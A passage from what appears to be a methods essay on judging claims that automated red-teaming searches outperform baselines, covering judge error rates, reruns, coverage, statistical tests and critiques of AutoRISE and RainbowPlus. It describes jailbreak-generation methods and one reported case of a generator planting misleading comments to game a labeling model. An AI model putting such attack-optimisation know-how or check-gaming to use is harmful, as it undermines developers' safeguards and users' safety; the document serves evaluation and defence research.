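For the two systems that measured 46 and 60 percent, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50 percent. The correction works only if it uses each system's own error rates. With the averages, a TPR of 83 percent and an FPR of 23 percent, the estimates would be 38 and 62 percent, so the correction would widen the measured gap even though the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns against sharing one set of error rates when the judge's quality differs between models. The same warning applies when it differs between attack methods.

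The formula is for single attempts. For a best-of-K rate, it is simpler to have people check the final verdict on each goal. Suppose the judge credits the guided search with success on 60 of 100 facts and the random arm with success on 55. People find that 80 percent of the search's successes and 90 percent of the random arm's are real, and that the judge missed a real error on 5 percent of the remaining facts in both arms. The corrected totals are 60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.05 = 50 for the search and 55 × 0.90 + 45 × 0.05, or about 52, for the random arm, so the search no longer leads.

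The sample has to include verdicts of "no failure", because a judge can also miss successful attacks. In Wan and colleagues' study, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes the researcher labeled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only flagged replies, since nearly all the others were refusals, so it can't show how many successes the judge missed.

Confirming a small difference takes many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent, and it flags 30 percent of a very large set of replies. Getting the estimate to within about five points either way takes roughly 200 labels. Confirming a five-point lead would take more than 200 labels for each arm, or a better judge. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, then using the remaining labels to measure whichever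 type of error adds more uncertainty.

The labels should come from the current run. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people on 80 percent of the cases its developers had used to tune it, but on only 51.9 percent of the full set. Human labels can also be unreliable. Wan and colleagues' annotator could tell whether code would run, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

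Some failures are much easier to judge than others. *ASPI* (2026) tested agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people and the model judge scored 0.905 on whether an attack had worked and 0.54 on how useful the agent had been. A tester can do less human checking if a fixed rule can detect the failure, as with a leaked password.

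### Fresh replies and unseen goals

An attack may succeed during the search because of a lucky reply from the target rather than a mistake by the judge. Sending each successful attack to the target several more times, and counting only the new attempts, corrects for this.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured a separate success rate for each attack. Their generator wrote 384 attacks, and they sent each one to the target 50 times, in a new conversation each time. Most of the rates were near zero, but a smaller group of attacks worked much more often. Trying each attack once isn't enough to identify that group, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails. Averaging single tries over all the attacks doesn't help either, because, as with goals, very different sets of rates can have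 the same average.

Freenor and colleagues then used these rates to improve the generator. They showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and had it write additional instructions for the generator. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. However, measuring the rates took 50 times as many queries to the target. Using those queries to try more attacks once each might have helped as much.

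A rule such as "at least two successes in ten fresh replies" may be enough for a comparison between arms. An attack with a 1 percent success rate would pass 0.4 percent of the time, and one with a 30 percent success rate, about the average for Best-of-N's winners, would pass 85 percent of the time. The tester should apply the rule to every winner in both arms and include the extra queries in both budgets.

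Rerunning an attack doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If a question reliably gets the reply "three years after 1871", the museum's string rule will count a failure in all ten reruns. Freenor and colleagues used GPT-4o as generator, target and judge, so any blind spot of that model could have affected all 50 repeats. Human checks are therefore most useful after the reruns, on the attacks that passed them.

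Some researchers also claim that their method produces a template, a list of strategies or a trained generator that works beyond the goals used to develop it. These products need a final test on goals not used in the search, since even a well-measured score can drop on new goals, as it did for the automatically designed agent scaffolds. A method that writes a new attack for each goal can be scored on the same goals with fresh replies, as long as its developers didn't tune the method on those goals.

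Unseen goals must also differ from the ones already used. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, were versions of the same request. A random split into development and test sets would almost certainly put some of them in each. The tester should group near-duplicates first and put each group entirely in one set.

### Measuring coverage

Success rates measure how often attacks work, but a team that wants a list of problems to fix needs to know how many different failures each arm found. Only 11 of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review evaluated the diversity of attacks.

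An arm can raise its raw count by finding the same failure repeatedly. In an invented example, two programs each send the museum's chatbot 2,000 questions, with no limit on which facts they cover. The guided search gets 200 wrong answers, of which 151 are about the clock tower and the other 49 are each about a different fact. The random arm gets 50 wrong answers about 40 facts.

| Measure | Guided search | Random arm |
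|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Different facts, at equal budget | 50 | 40 |
| Different facts, in 50 wrong answers | about 13 | 40 |

The raw count makes the search look four times as good. At equal budget, it found only a quarter more facts that need fixing. The last row shows what a member of staff would learn from reading 50 wrong answers drawn at random from each arm. In general, if an arm has N successes, of which Nᵢ belong to failure i, the expected number of different failures in a sample of n is

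Σᵢ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

The number found at equal budget matters more when a team can sort its results automatically, while the number found at equal sample size matters more when people have to read every result.

These measures require a rule for when two failures are the same. Many programs instead measure how similar the prompts are. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attack generators trained by reinforcement learning, describes a common method that turns each prompt into a vector and rewards low cosine similarity to earlier prompts. This can stop a generator from repeating itself, but it doesn't count failures. A hundred differently worded questions may all expose the same wrong date, and two nearly identical questions about different towers may expose two errors. A better rule is to group failures by what the developer would have to fix.

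Counting the categories that each arm reached can show gaps, such as a search that found no errors in the chatbot's answers about opening hours. But a search can also exploit the step that assigns the categories. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that wrote programming puzzles and filed them by the skills they required. When it started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The labeling model copied those skills into its labels, and most of the archive filled with mislabeled puzzles. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeling model.

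In red-teaming, the labeling model should see only the question and the target's reply, not the category the generator was aiming for. Rainbow Teaming doesn't check whether its prompts belong in the cells it assigns them to, so a comparison of coverage would need to relabel the results from both methods. If one successful attack is enough to count a category as reached, a single false alarm can inflate the count. Requiring two confirmed successes per category would reduce this problem.

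Severity needs a graded score. Souly and colleagues' judge gives each reply

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies, is fully convincing and is half as specific as it could be scores 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant reply with no usable content.

This score measures how fully the target answered, not how much harm the answer could do, so a complete answer to a mild request gets a 1 while a partial answer to a dangerous one gets less. The tester should therefore also weight the goals by their consequences, and set the weights before the run. The museum might weight a wrong opening time five times as heavily as a wrong construction date, because visitors could arrive to find the museum closed.

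Comparing the worst failure from each arm requires equal numbers of replies, because the maximum tends to rise with each additional reply. Average severity doesn't have this problem, but it can fall when an arm finds minor failures on top of serious ones. Counting the different failures above a fixed severity, at equal budget, avoids both problems.

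## What a claim of outperformance requires

Once both arms have the same goals, budget and judge, a tester can compare their results, such as the museum's 60 wrong facts from guided search and 55 from random generation. The claims this comparison can support depend on what the second arm was and how much both results would change in a rerun. Each of the usual claims needs a different second arm.

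| Claim | Comparison it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We found failures" | none | whether a cheaper method would have found them too |
| "It beats trying again" | the plain request, sent as many times as the search queried the target | whether random rewording would have done as well |
| "Selection helps" | the same generator and budget, but with a rule that ignores scores when it picks parents | whether the whole method beats a simpler one |
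| "It beats experts" | people who attack the same target live, at a stated price per hour | whether other experts would have done better |
| "It is better in general" | the strongest of these baselines, on several targets, goal sets and budgets | how it does on targets unlike the ones tested |

Evidence that a program outperforms one baseline doesn't show that it outperforms the others. For example, a program can beat three tired experts and still do worse than sending the plain request 500 times.

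Chouldechova and colleagues compare claims about attacks to claims about a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. The difference in survival rates describes the patients in the trial. The claim that future patients would also do better is an inference and needs at least a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior is a judgment that also depends on side effects and price. Papers on attack generators often go from description to inference to judgment in one sentence, moving from "achieved more goals" to "is more effective".

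### The objection that finding failures is enough

Some testers will object that none of this matters when the purpose of red-teaming is to find failures. If the museum finds a wrong date for the clock tower, the staff should correct it even if a random program would have found it in half the time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red-teaming as a type of "existence proof" that reveals unexpected behavior, and they exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

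The objection applies only to the first claim in the table. A company choosing which tool to license is comparing tools, and so is a researcher who publishes a new algorithm because it does better than an old one. A developer who says that a chatbot withstood a powerful attack also relies on a comparison, because the attack's power makes the result reassuring. Even the first claim requires somebody to confirm that the reported failure is not a false alarm.

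### Why whole runs are the unit

A guided search may find a confusing question early and spend the rest of its run on variations of it, or it may never find that question. Because all the questions in a run share this history, 2,000 questions from one run are closer to one observation of the method than to 2,000. To measure how much the method's results vary, the tester has to rerun it with new random seeds and record one total for each run.

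Researchers who study randomized programs have often skipped this step. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used such programs. Half relied on a single run, only five included any statistical testing, and none reported a standardized measure of the size of the difference. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzers, which are programs that send randomly varied inputs to software to make it crash. Seventeen didn't mention the number of runs, which Klees and colleagues take to mean one. Of the 15 that did several runs, 12 didn't indicate how much the results varied. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) checked another set of fuzzing papers and found none that used the 30 runs Klees and colleagues had recommended.

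Comparing one run of each method can give the opposite ranking from comparing many runs. Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with a variant called AFLFast on a program named nm. In one run of each, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800. Across 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

But repeating the runs doesn't make up for a missing baseline. Arcuri and Briand describe a prize-winning paper that used evolution to repair bugs and ran its program 100 times on each bug, but didn't compare it with random search. Each run began with 40 random variations. For half of the bugs, the program needed an average of 41 evaluations or fewer, so it usually found a repair before evolution started.

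### Comparing two sets of runs

Suppose the museum runs both arms five times (the numbers are invented again). Guided search exposes 58, 60, 61, 63 and 66 wrong facts, and random generation exposes 52, 54, 57, 59 and 62. The averages are 61.6 and 56.8. To see how consistent the lead is, the museum can compare every search run with every random run, which gives 25 pairs. The search run is ahead in 21 of them. In general, with m runs x of one method and n runs y of another,

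Â₁₂ = [number of pairs with x > y + ½ × number of pairs with x = y] / (m·n)

which here is 21/25, or 0.84. This is the *Vargha–Delaney effect size*, the same measure as Gideoni and colleagues' probability of improvement and EvoTox's effect sizes, which came from 100 repeats.

The *Mann–Whitney test* uses the same pairs to estimate how often luck would produce a split at least this uneven if the two methods were equally good. This probability is the p-value, which is about 0.10 for five runs per arm and a count of 21. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the museum's lead would not qualify. With ten runs per arm and the same effect size, p would be about 0.01. Three runs per arm can never reach 0.05 on this test, because p is 0.10 even if all three search runs beat all three random runs.

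Arcuri and Briand prefer the Mann–Whitney test to the better-known t-test, which compares averages and works best when results cluster symmetrically around them. The number of queries to a first success is skewed. If each random query succeeds with probability 1 percent, the average wait is 100 queries, but half of the runs succeed within 69 and a few take several hundred. A method that always needs exactly 85 queries has a better average, yet random search finishes before it 57 percent of the time. The t-test would favor the 85-query method for its lower average, and the Mann–Whitney test would favor random search because it finishes first in most pairs of runs. Both results would be correct. A tester who pays for every query should compare averages, while one who wants to know which method will probably succeed first should compare pairs of runs.

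A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. Two different programs rarely perform identically, so with enough runs almost any difference becomes significant, including one too small to matter. The report should give the effect size with a *confidence interval*, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, Â₁₂ is 0.54 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.59. The interval includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with no difference. They also rule out a large difference, which readers couldn't learn from "not significant" alone.

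How many runs are enough depends on what each one costs. Arcuri and Briand recommend thousands when runs take little compute, and note that even 100 may be too few to confirm an apparent difference. Thirty has become the convention in fuzzing, and *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing evaluations, repeats it. Few red-teaming teams could pay for 30 full runs of a generator built on a large model. Five or ten runs, reported with an interval that reflects their uncertainty, are still far more informative than one. A team that can afford only one run should say so and limit its claims to that run.

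**Equal tuning.** The tests assume that both arms were fixed before the comparison. If a developer tries ten settings of the search on the test goals and reports the best, the p-value understates the probability of getting a lead that large by chance. A search that is no better than its baseline has about a 2.5 percent chance of a significant lead in one fair comparison, but about a 22 percent chance of at least one such lead in ten independent comparisons. The developer can avoid this problem by giving both arms the same number of tuning trials on development goals, freezing them, and running the test goals once. If several comparisons are necessary, dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5 percent.

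### A ten-point lead on 100 goals

Two arms tested on the same 100 goals can also be compared goal by goal. Suppose guided search achieves 60 of them and its baseline 50, in one run each.

| | Baseline achieves it | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search achieves it | 42 | 18 |
| Search fails | 8 | 32 |

The arms had the same result on 74 goals, which give no reason to prefer either. The whole lead comes from the other 26. If the two methods were equally good on every goal, each of these 26 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The *exact McNemar test* works out how often 26 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

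p = 2 × Σₖ C(26, k) / 2²⁶, for k from 18 to 26

This comes to about 0.08. Chance alone would produce a lead this large, in either direction, about one time in 13, so it could explain the ten points.

Pairing the goals was still worthwhile. A test that treats the two totals as coming from separate sets of 100 goals gives a p-value of about 0.2, because it has to allow for one set being easier than the other.

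The totals alone don't determine the result. In each of these rows, the search leads by ten goals out of 100:

| Goals only the search achieved | Goals only the baseline achieved | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

Readers therefore cannot judge the lead if a paper publishes only "60 percent against 50." They also need a list of which goals each arm achieved, which would fit in one small file. The museum's lead, 60 against 55, looks even weaker. Its search exposed 14 facts that the random arm missed, and the random arm exposed nine that the search missed, which gives a p-value of 0.40.

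The choice of test matters when a result is this close. A common shortcut for McNemar's test approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve, and on 18 against 8 it gives a p-value of 0.0499. A tester who picks the test after seeing the data can therefore choose whether the result counts as significant. The corresponding confidence interval for the lead runs from just above zero to about 20 points, which is more informative than which side of 0.05 the p-value fell on. If 200 goals had split in the same proportions, 36 to 16, p would be below 0.01 by either method.

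Someone who has to choose a tool today can still consider the ten-point difference. Arcuri and Briand argue that when two methods require the same resources, a practitioner should take the one that did better, whatever the p-value, because there is even less evidence for the other one. A published claim that the search outperforms its baseline needs stronger evidence, because other people will build on it.

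The coin-toss reasoning also assumes that goals are independent, which is roughly true if the program starts afresh on each one. A program that keeps an archive or learns from goal to goal can win a dozen goals through one lucky discovery, and those dozen wins should then count as one toss. Near-duplicate goals cause the same problem. In either case, the tester needs several runs of each arm. One way to use them all is the *bootstrap*, in which a computer draws runs and goals at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and calculates the lead in that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the tester reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the leads.

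### How quickly "in general" fails

A significant lead on one target with one set of goals is not evidence of a lead on other targets. Klees and colleagues show how much results can shift when an evaluator changes a single condition. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs over about 30 runs, all on nm. The *seed* here is the file the fuzzer starts from, not a random seed.

| Starting files | Time | AFL | AFLFast |
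|---|---|---|---|
| one empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| one valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast is far ahead in the first row, and the two fuzzers are level in the second. In the last two rows, the leading fuzzer changes as the time limit grows, and both differences are statistically significant. Four evaluators could each have run a careful experiment, with 30 runs and a proper test, and published conflicting conclusions about the same two fuzzers.

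The value of guidance depended on the starting file. Klees and colleagues also ran AFL with its coverage feedback turned off, which makes it an unguided fuzzer. On the video program FFmpeg, starting from an empty file, the unguided fuzzer found no crashing inputs and ordinary AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from a valid video, the unguided fuzzer found 5,000 and ordinary AFL found 102. A researcher who tested only the empty file would have concluded that guidance was essential.

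These counts can also overstate how many bugs were found, because one bug can produce many crashing inputs. On another program, Klees and colleagues applied later bug fixes one at a time and checked which crashes each one removed. Nine fixes stopped all 57,142 inputs that AFL's rule had counted as distinct from crashing the program. AFLFast had found many more of these inputs than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

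For attack generators, the seed prompts and the goals correspond to the starting file. To claim that a generator is better in general, a paper needs to test it with a few sets of each, on targets from different developers, and plot success against budget. The goals also need to represent the kind the claim is about. Readers can't use a statistical test to determine whether 100 requests picked by one research team resemble the requests that a company worries about.

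### AutoRISE

AutoRISE, from April 2026, is a good case for the table because it includes a carefully matched ablation. A coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) edits the program that writes the attacks. A fixed harness runs each version for 300 seconds and has three judge models vote on every reply. Success rate makes up 60 percent of the score, and the rest is divided equally among the variety of the prompts, their novelty, and how many harm categories and targets they succeeded on. The agent keeps an edit if the score rises and otherwise returns to the previous version. It also receives a breakdown of what failed and why.

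In the ablation, Gautam and colleagues ran three arms against GPT-4.1, each for 30 cycles from the same starting program. The arms differed only in what the agent could edit.

| What the agent could edit | Highest success rate in any cycle | Average success rate, cycles 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| numbers, such as weights and temperatures | 55% | 46% |
| numbers and new text templates | 83% | 64% |
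| any of the code | 85% | 79% |

The average over the later cycles is the better guide, because luck inflates a maximum over 30 noisy cycles. On that average, unrestricted editing leads templates by 15 points and numbers by 33 points. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the gain "is causal to the action space".

This claim goes further than the design supports. The paper's main text mentions no repeat searches, so each arm appears to be a single run. The 13 later cycles aren't independent repeats, because each starts from the program produced by the earlier ones. If the unrestricted agent had a good idea at cycle 10, every later cycle would benefit from it, but a second run might not produce that idea. The order of the three arms is plausible and the gaps are large, but we can't tell how they compare with the variation between runs.

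Elsewhere, the paper reports averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Each run sent the same finished prompts to the targets, so the standard deviation reflects how much the targets' replies vary. It doesn't include variation between searches, and a new search could produce quite different prompts.

The ablation also doesn't test whether selection helps, because all three agents saw the scores and kept only the edits that raised them. In a test of selection, the same agent would write 30 programs from the original file without seeing any results, and the harness would score them all afterwards. Independent sampling like this did surprisingly well against more complicated systems in code evolution. AutoRISE's agent may well gain more from feedback than those systems did, because it gets detailed diagnostics as well as a score, but the experiment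 hasn't been done.

The 17-point lead reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different comparison. Gautam and colleagues ran two longer searches and kept 200 successful prompts from each. They sent these prompts, and prompts from eight existing collections, to 11 models. On the five models not used in the searches, the better of the two new sets succeeded 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent for the best existing collection.

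| Model not used in the search | First new set | Second new set | Best existing collection on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

Much of the lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of a model that the first search targeted. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the first set averages 28.0 percent and the best existing collection 19.5 percent, and an existing collection beats the first set on two of the remaining four models. The second set, which came from a search against two harder targets, leads on four of the five models and ties on the fifth. This is decent evidence that its prompts also work on models that the search did not target.

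The comparison with existing collections is weaker evidence about the search, because those collections are only published sets. Each contains its own requests, so the goals can't be paired, and some of the difference may come from easier goals. Several, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain requests with no attack added. Testers didn't adapt the collections' prompts to the target. The new sets contain only prompts that had already succeeded at least once during a search, but this is less of an advantage than it sounds, because only about 29 percent worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43 percent on o4-mini when Gautam and colleagues retried them.

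The same three judges guided the search and graded the results. Gautam and colleagues checked the judges against 1,100 human verdicts and then replaced an earlier grading rubric, under which a third of the flagged replies were false alarms. The new rubric reduced that share to about 9 percent. But the replies in this check came from existing data sets, and a search that spends 150 cycles optimizing for the judges' grades could produce a higher rate of false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each attack method.

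AutoRISE therefore supports "we found failures" and the narrower but useful claim that, for about $116 in API fees, an agent can produce prompts that transfer better than well-known collections. The ablation suggests that freedom to edit code helps on GPT-4.1. The paper doesn't compare its method with a plain request repeated for a matched number of tries, an unguided agent or a human group, so it can't support the three claims in the middle of the table.

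### RainbowPlus

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes the archive in Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt in each cell and has a judge compare each new prompt with the stored one. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6, where the score is the judge model's probability that the reply is unsafe, so a cell can supply many different parents.

Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six sets of starting prompts, running each method for 1,000 iterations. RainbowPlus had the higher success rate in all 24 combinations of model and prompt set, usually by a wide margin. On Gemma 2 9B with one of the sets, it reached 89 percent and Rainbow Teaming 3 percent. The 89 percent is for a variant of RainbowPlus that reports only the top-scoring prompt in each cell, to match Rainbow Teaming, which stores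 one prompt per cell. The version that reports all its prompts reached 83 percent.

A result that points the same way 24 times is not luck in any ordinary sense. The doubts concern the budget and the cause. An iteration of RainbowPlus involves 20 attempts at variation, and the two methods' running times differ in both directions:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 hours | 10.8 hours |
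| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Ministral 8B | 2.5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.2 hours | 8.4 hours |

RainbowPlus made its largest gains on Gemma, where it ran for seven times as long as the method it was compared with. On Llama and Qwen it did better in less time, which is much stronger evidence in its favor. RainbowPlus changed both the archive and the scoring, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Both methods used scores throughout, so it also doesn't show what the same generator would have found without them. The judges that guided and graded RainbowPlus were two sizes of the same model, Llama Guard 3, and may share mistakes.

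Dang and colleagues base a broader claim on a second experiment, which compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 target models. They allowed 400 iterations with ten variations each, or about ten candidates per request, and counted a request as a success if any candidate worked. RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1 percent of requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other methods, on 77.2 percent.

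Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, on which RainbowPlus achieved 79.0 percent of the goals and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3. On the other 11 models, the average lead is 0.3 points. RainbowPlus was ahead on eight of the 12 models, level on one and behind on three. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the newer targets, RainbowPlus achieved 6.0 percent and AutoDAN-Turbo 20.5. For the ten open models, Dang and colleagues took the rivals' figures from earlier papers, so the methods may also have been tested with different judges and settings.

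The paper includes the plain request as one of its nine methods, which allows a rough check of the claim that RainbowPlus beats repeating that request. On Llama 2, the plain request succeeded on 0.8 percent of goals. If that is a one-shot rate, ten repeats could have succeeded on at most 8 percent, which would happen if all goals were equally hard. RainbowPlus succeeded on 79 percent, so the claim almost certainly holds on Llama 2 if both tests used comparable judges and temperatures. On GPT-4.1 Nano, the plain request succeeded on 3.3 percent of goals, and ten repeats could have succeeded on anywhere from 3 to 29 percent. RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0 percent, which may be no better than asking ten times.

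There is good evidence that RainbowPlus outperforms Rainbow Teaming on small open models, at least as Dang and colleagues ran both methods. Claiming that it is better in general would require a lead over AutoDAN-Turbo that doesn't depend on a single model, and claiming that selection helps would require comparison with an unguided arm.

### When the search finds nothing

A developer may want to report that a search found no failures in a new model. This is also a comparative claim, because it matters only if the search would have found failures that existed. Readers need more information to judge this result than to judge a success, which they can check by reading the model's reply.

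A search can find nothing for most of its budget and then succeed many times, so its result can depend on how long it ran. In Klees and colleagues' tests of the fuzzer AFL on the image program gif2png, the median number of crashes was still zero after 13 hours but about 40 after 20 hours. The report should state the budget in target queries and in money, and show how the fitness scores changed over time. If the scores were still rising at the end, the search stopped too early. If every score was zero throughout, the search was effectively random.

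If n independent tries all fail and n is large, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A random baseline that sends 2,000 candidates without a success could therefore still have a success rate of 0.15 percent per candidate. Candidates from a guided search depend on each other, so the tester has to count runs instead. If five runs find nothing, the method could still succeed in up to 45 percent of runs, at the same confidence level.

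When only some runs fail, the tester shouldn't average in the failed runs' query counts as if those runs had succeeded. If seven of ten runs succeed after an average of 300 queries and three reach the limit of 1,000 without succeeding, leaving out the three gives an average of 300, and counting them as 1,000 gives 510. Both averages are too low, because the three runs would have needed more than 1,000 queries. Statisticians call such data *censored*. Arcuri and Briand suggest comparing the share of runs that succeed within the limit with Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts of successes and failures. They add that a tester can make the same comparison at half the limit without any new runs.

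**What the other arms found.** If random search succeeds where guided search doesn't, the guided search probably has a fault, but this conclusion also requires enough runs. Three successes in ten random runs against none in ten guided runs gives a p-value of 0.21 on Fisher's exact test.

A claim of outperformance should include evidence that the search can find a failure known to exist. Klees and colleagues recommend testing fuzzers on programs with known bugs, and the same can be done with chatbots. The museum could copy its chatbot, plant 20 wrong facts that come out only under certain wordings, and run the search on the copy. If the search exposes 16 of the 20, it finds about 80 percent of errors like these, with a confidence interval from 56 to 94 percent. If it exposes only two, finding no errors in the real chatbot is very weak evidence that there are none. Planted errors may be easier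 to find than natural ones, so the museum should explain in its report how it made them.

A paper that claims outperformance should report how many candidates reached the target after any generator refusals and filtering. People should also read a sample of the replies that the judge marked harmless, starting with those with the highest fitness, to check for harmful replies it missed.

The report must also identify the exact version of the target, its system prompt and any filters around it, the goals, the seeds, and the date. A full statement from the museum might then read as follows:

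> Between March 2 and March 6, we ran our search five times against version 3 of the chatbot. Each run had 20 questions on each of 100 facts. The chatbot received 9,640 questions, and the judge flagged no wrong answers. Two staff members read 300 of the replies, including the 100 highest-scoring ones, and found none either. Fresh generation with the same number of questions also found nothing. On a copy with 20 planted errors, the search found 16. We did not test conversations of more than one question, and no quiz writer took part.
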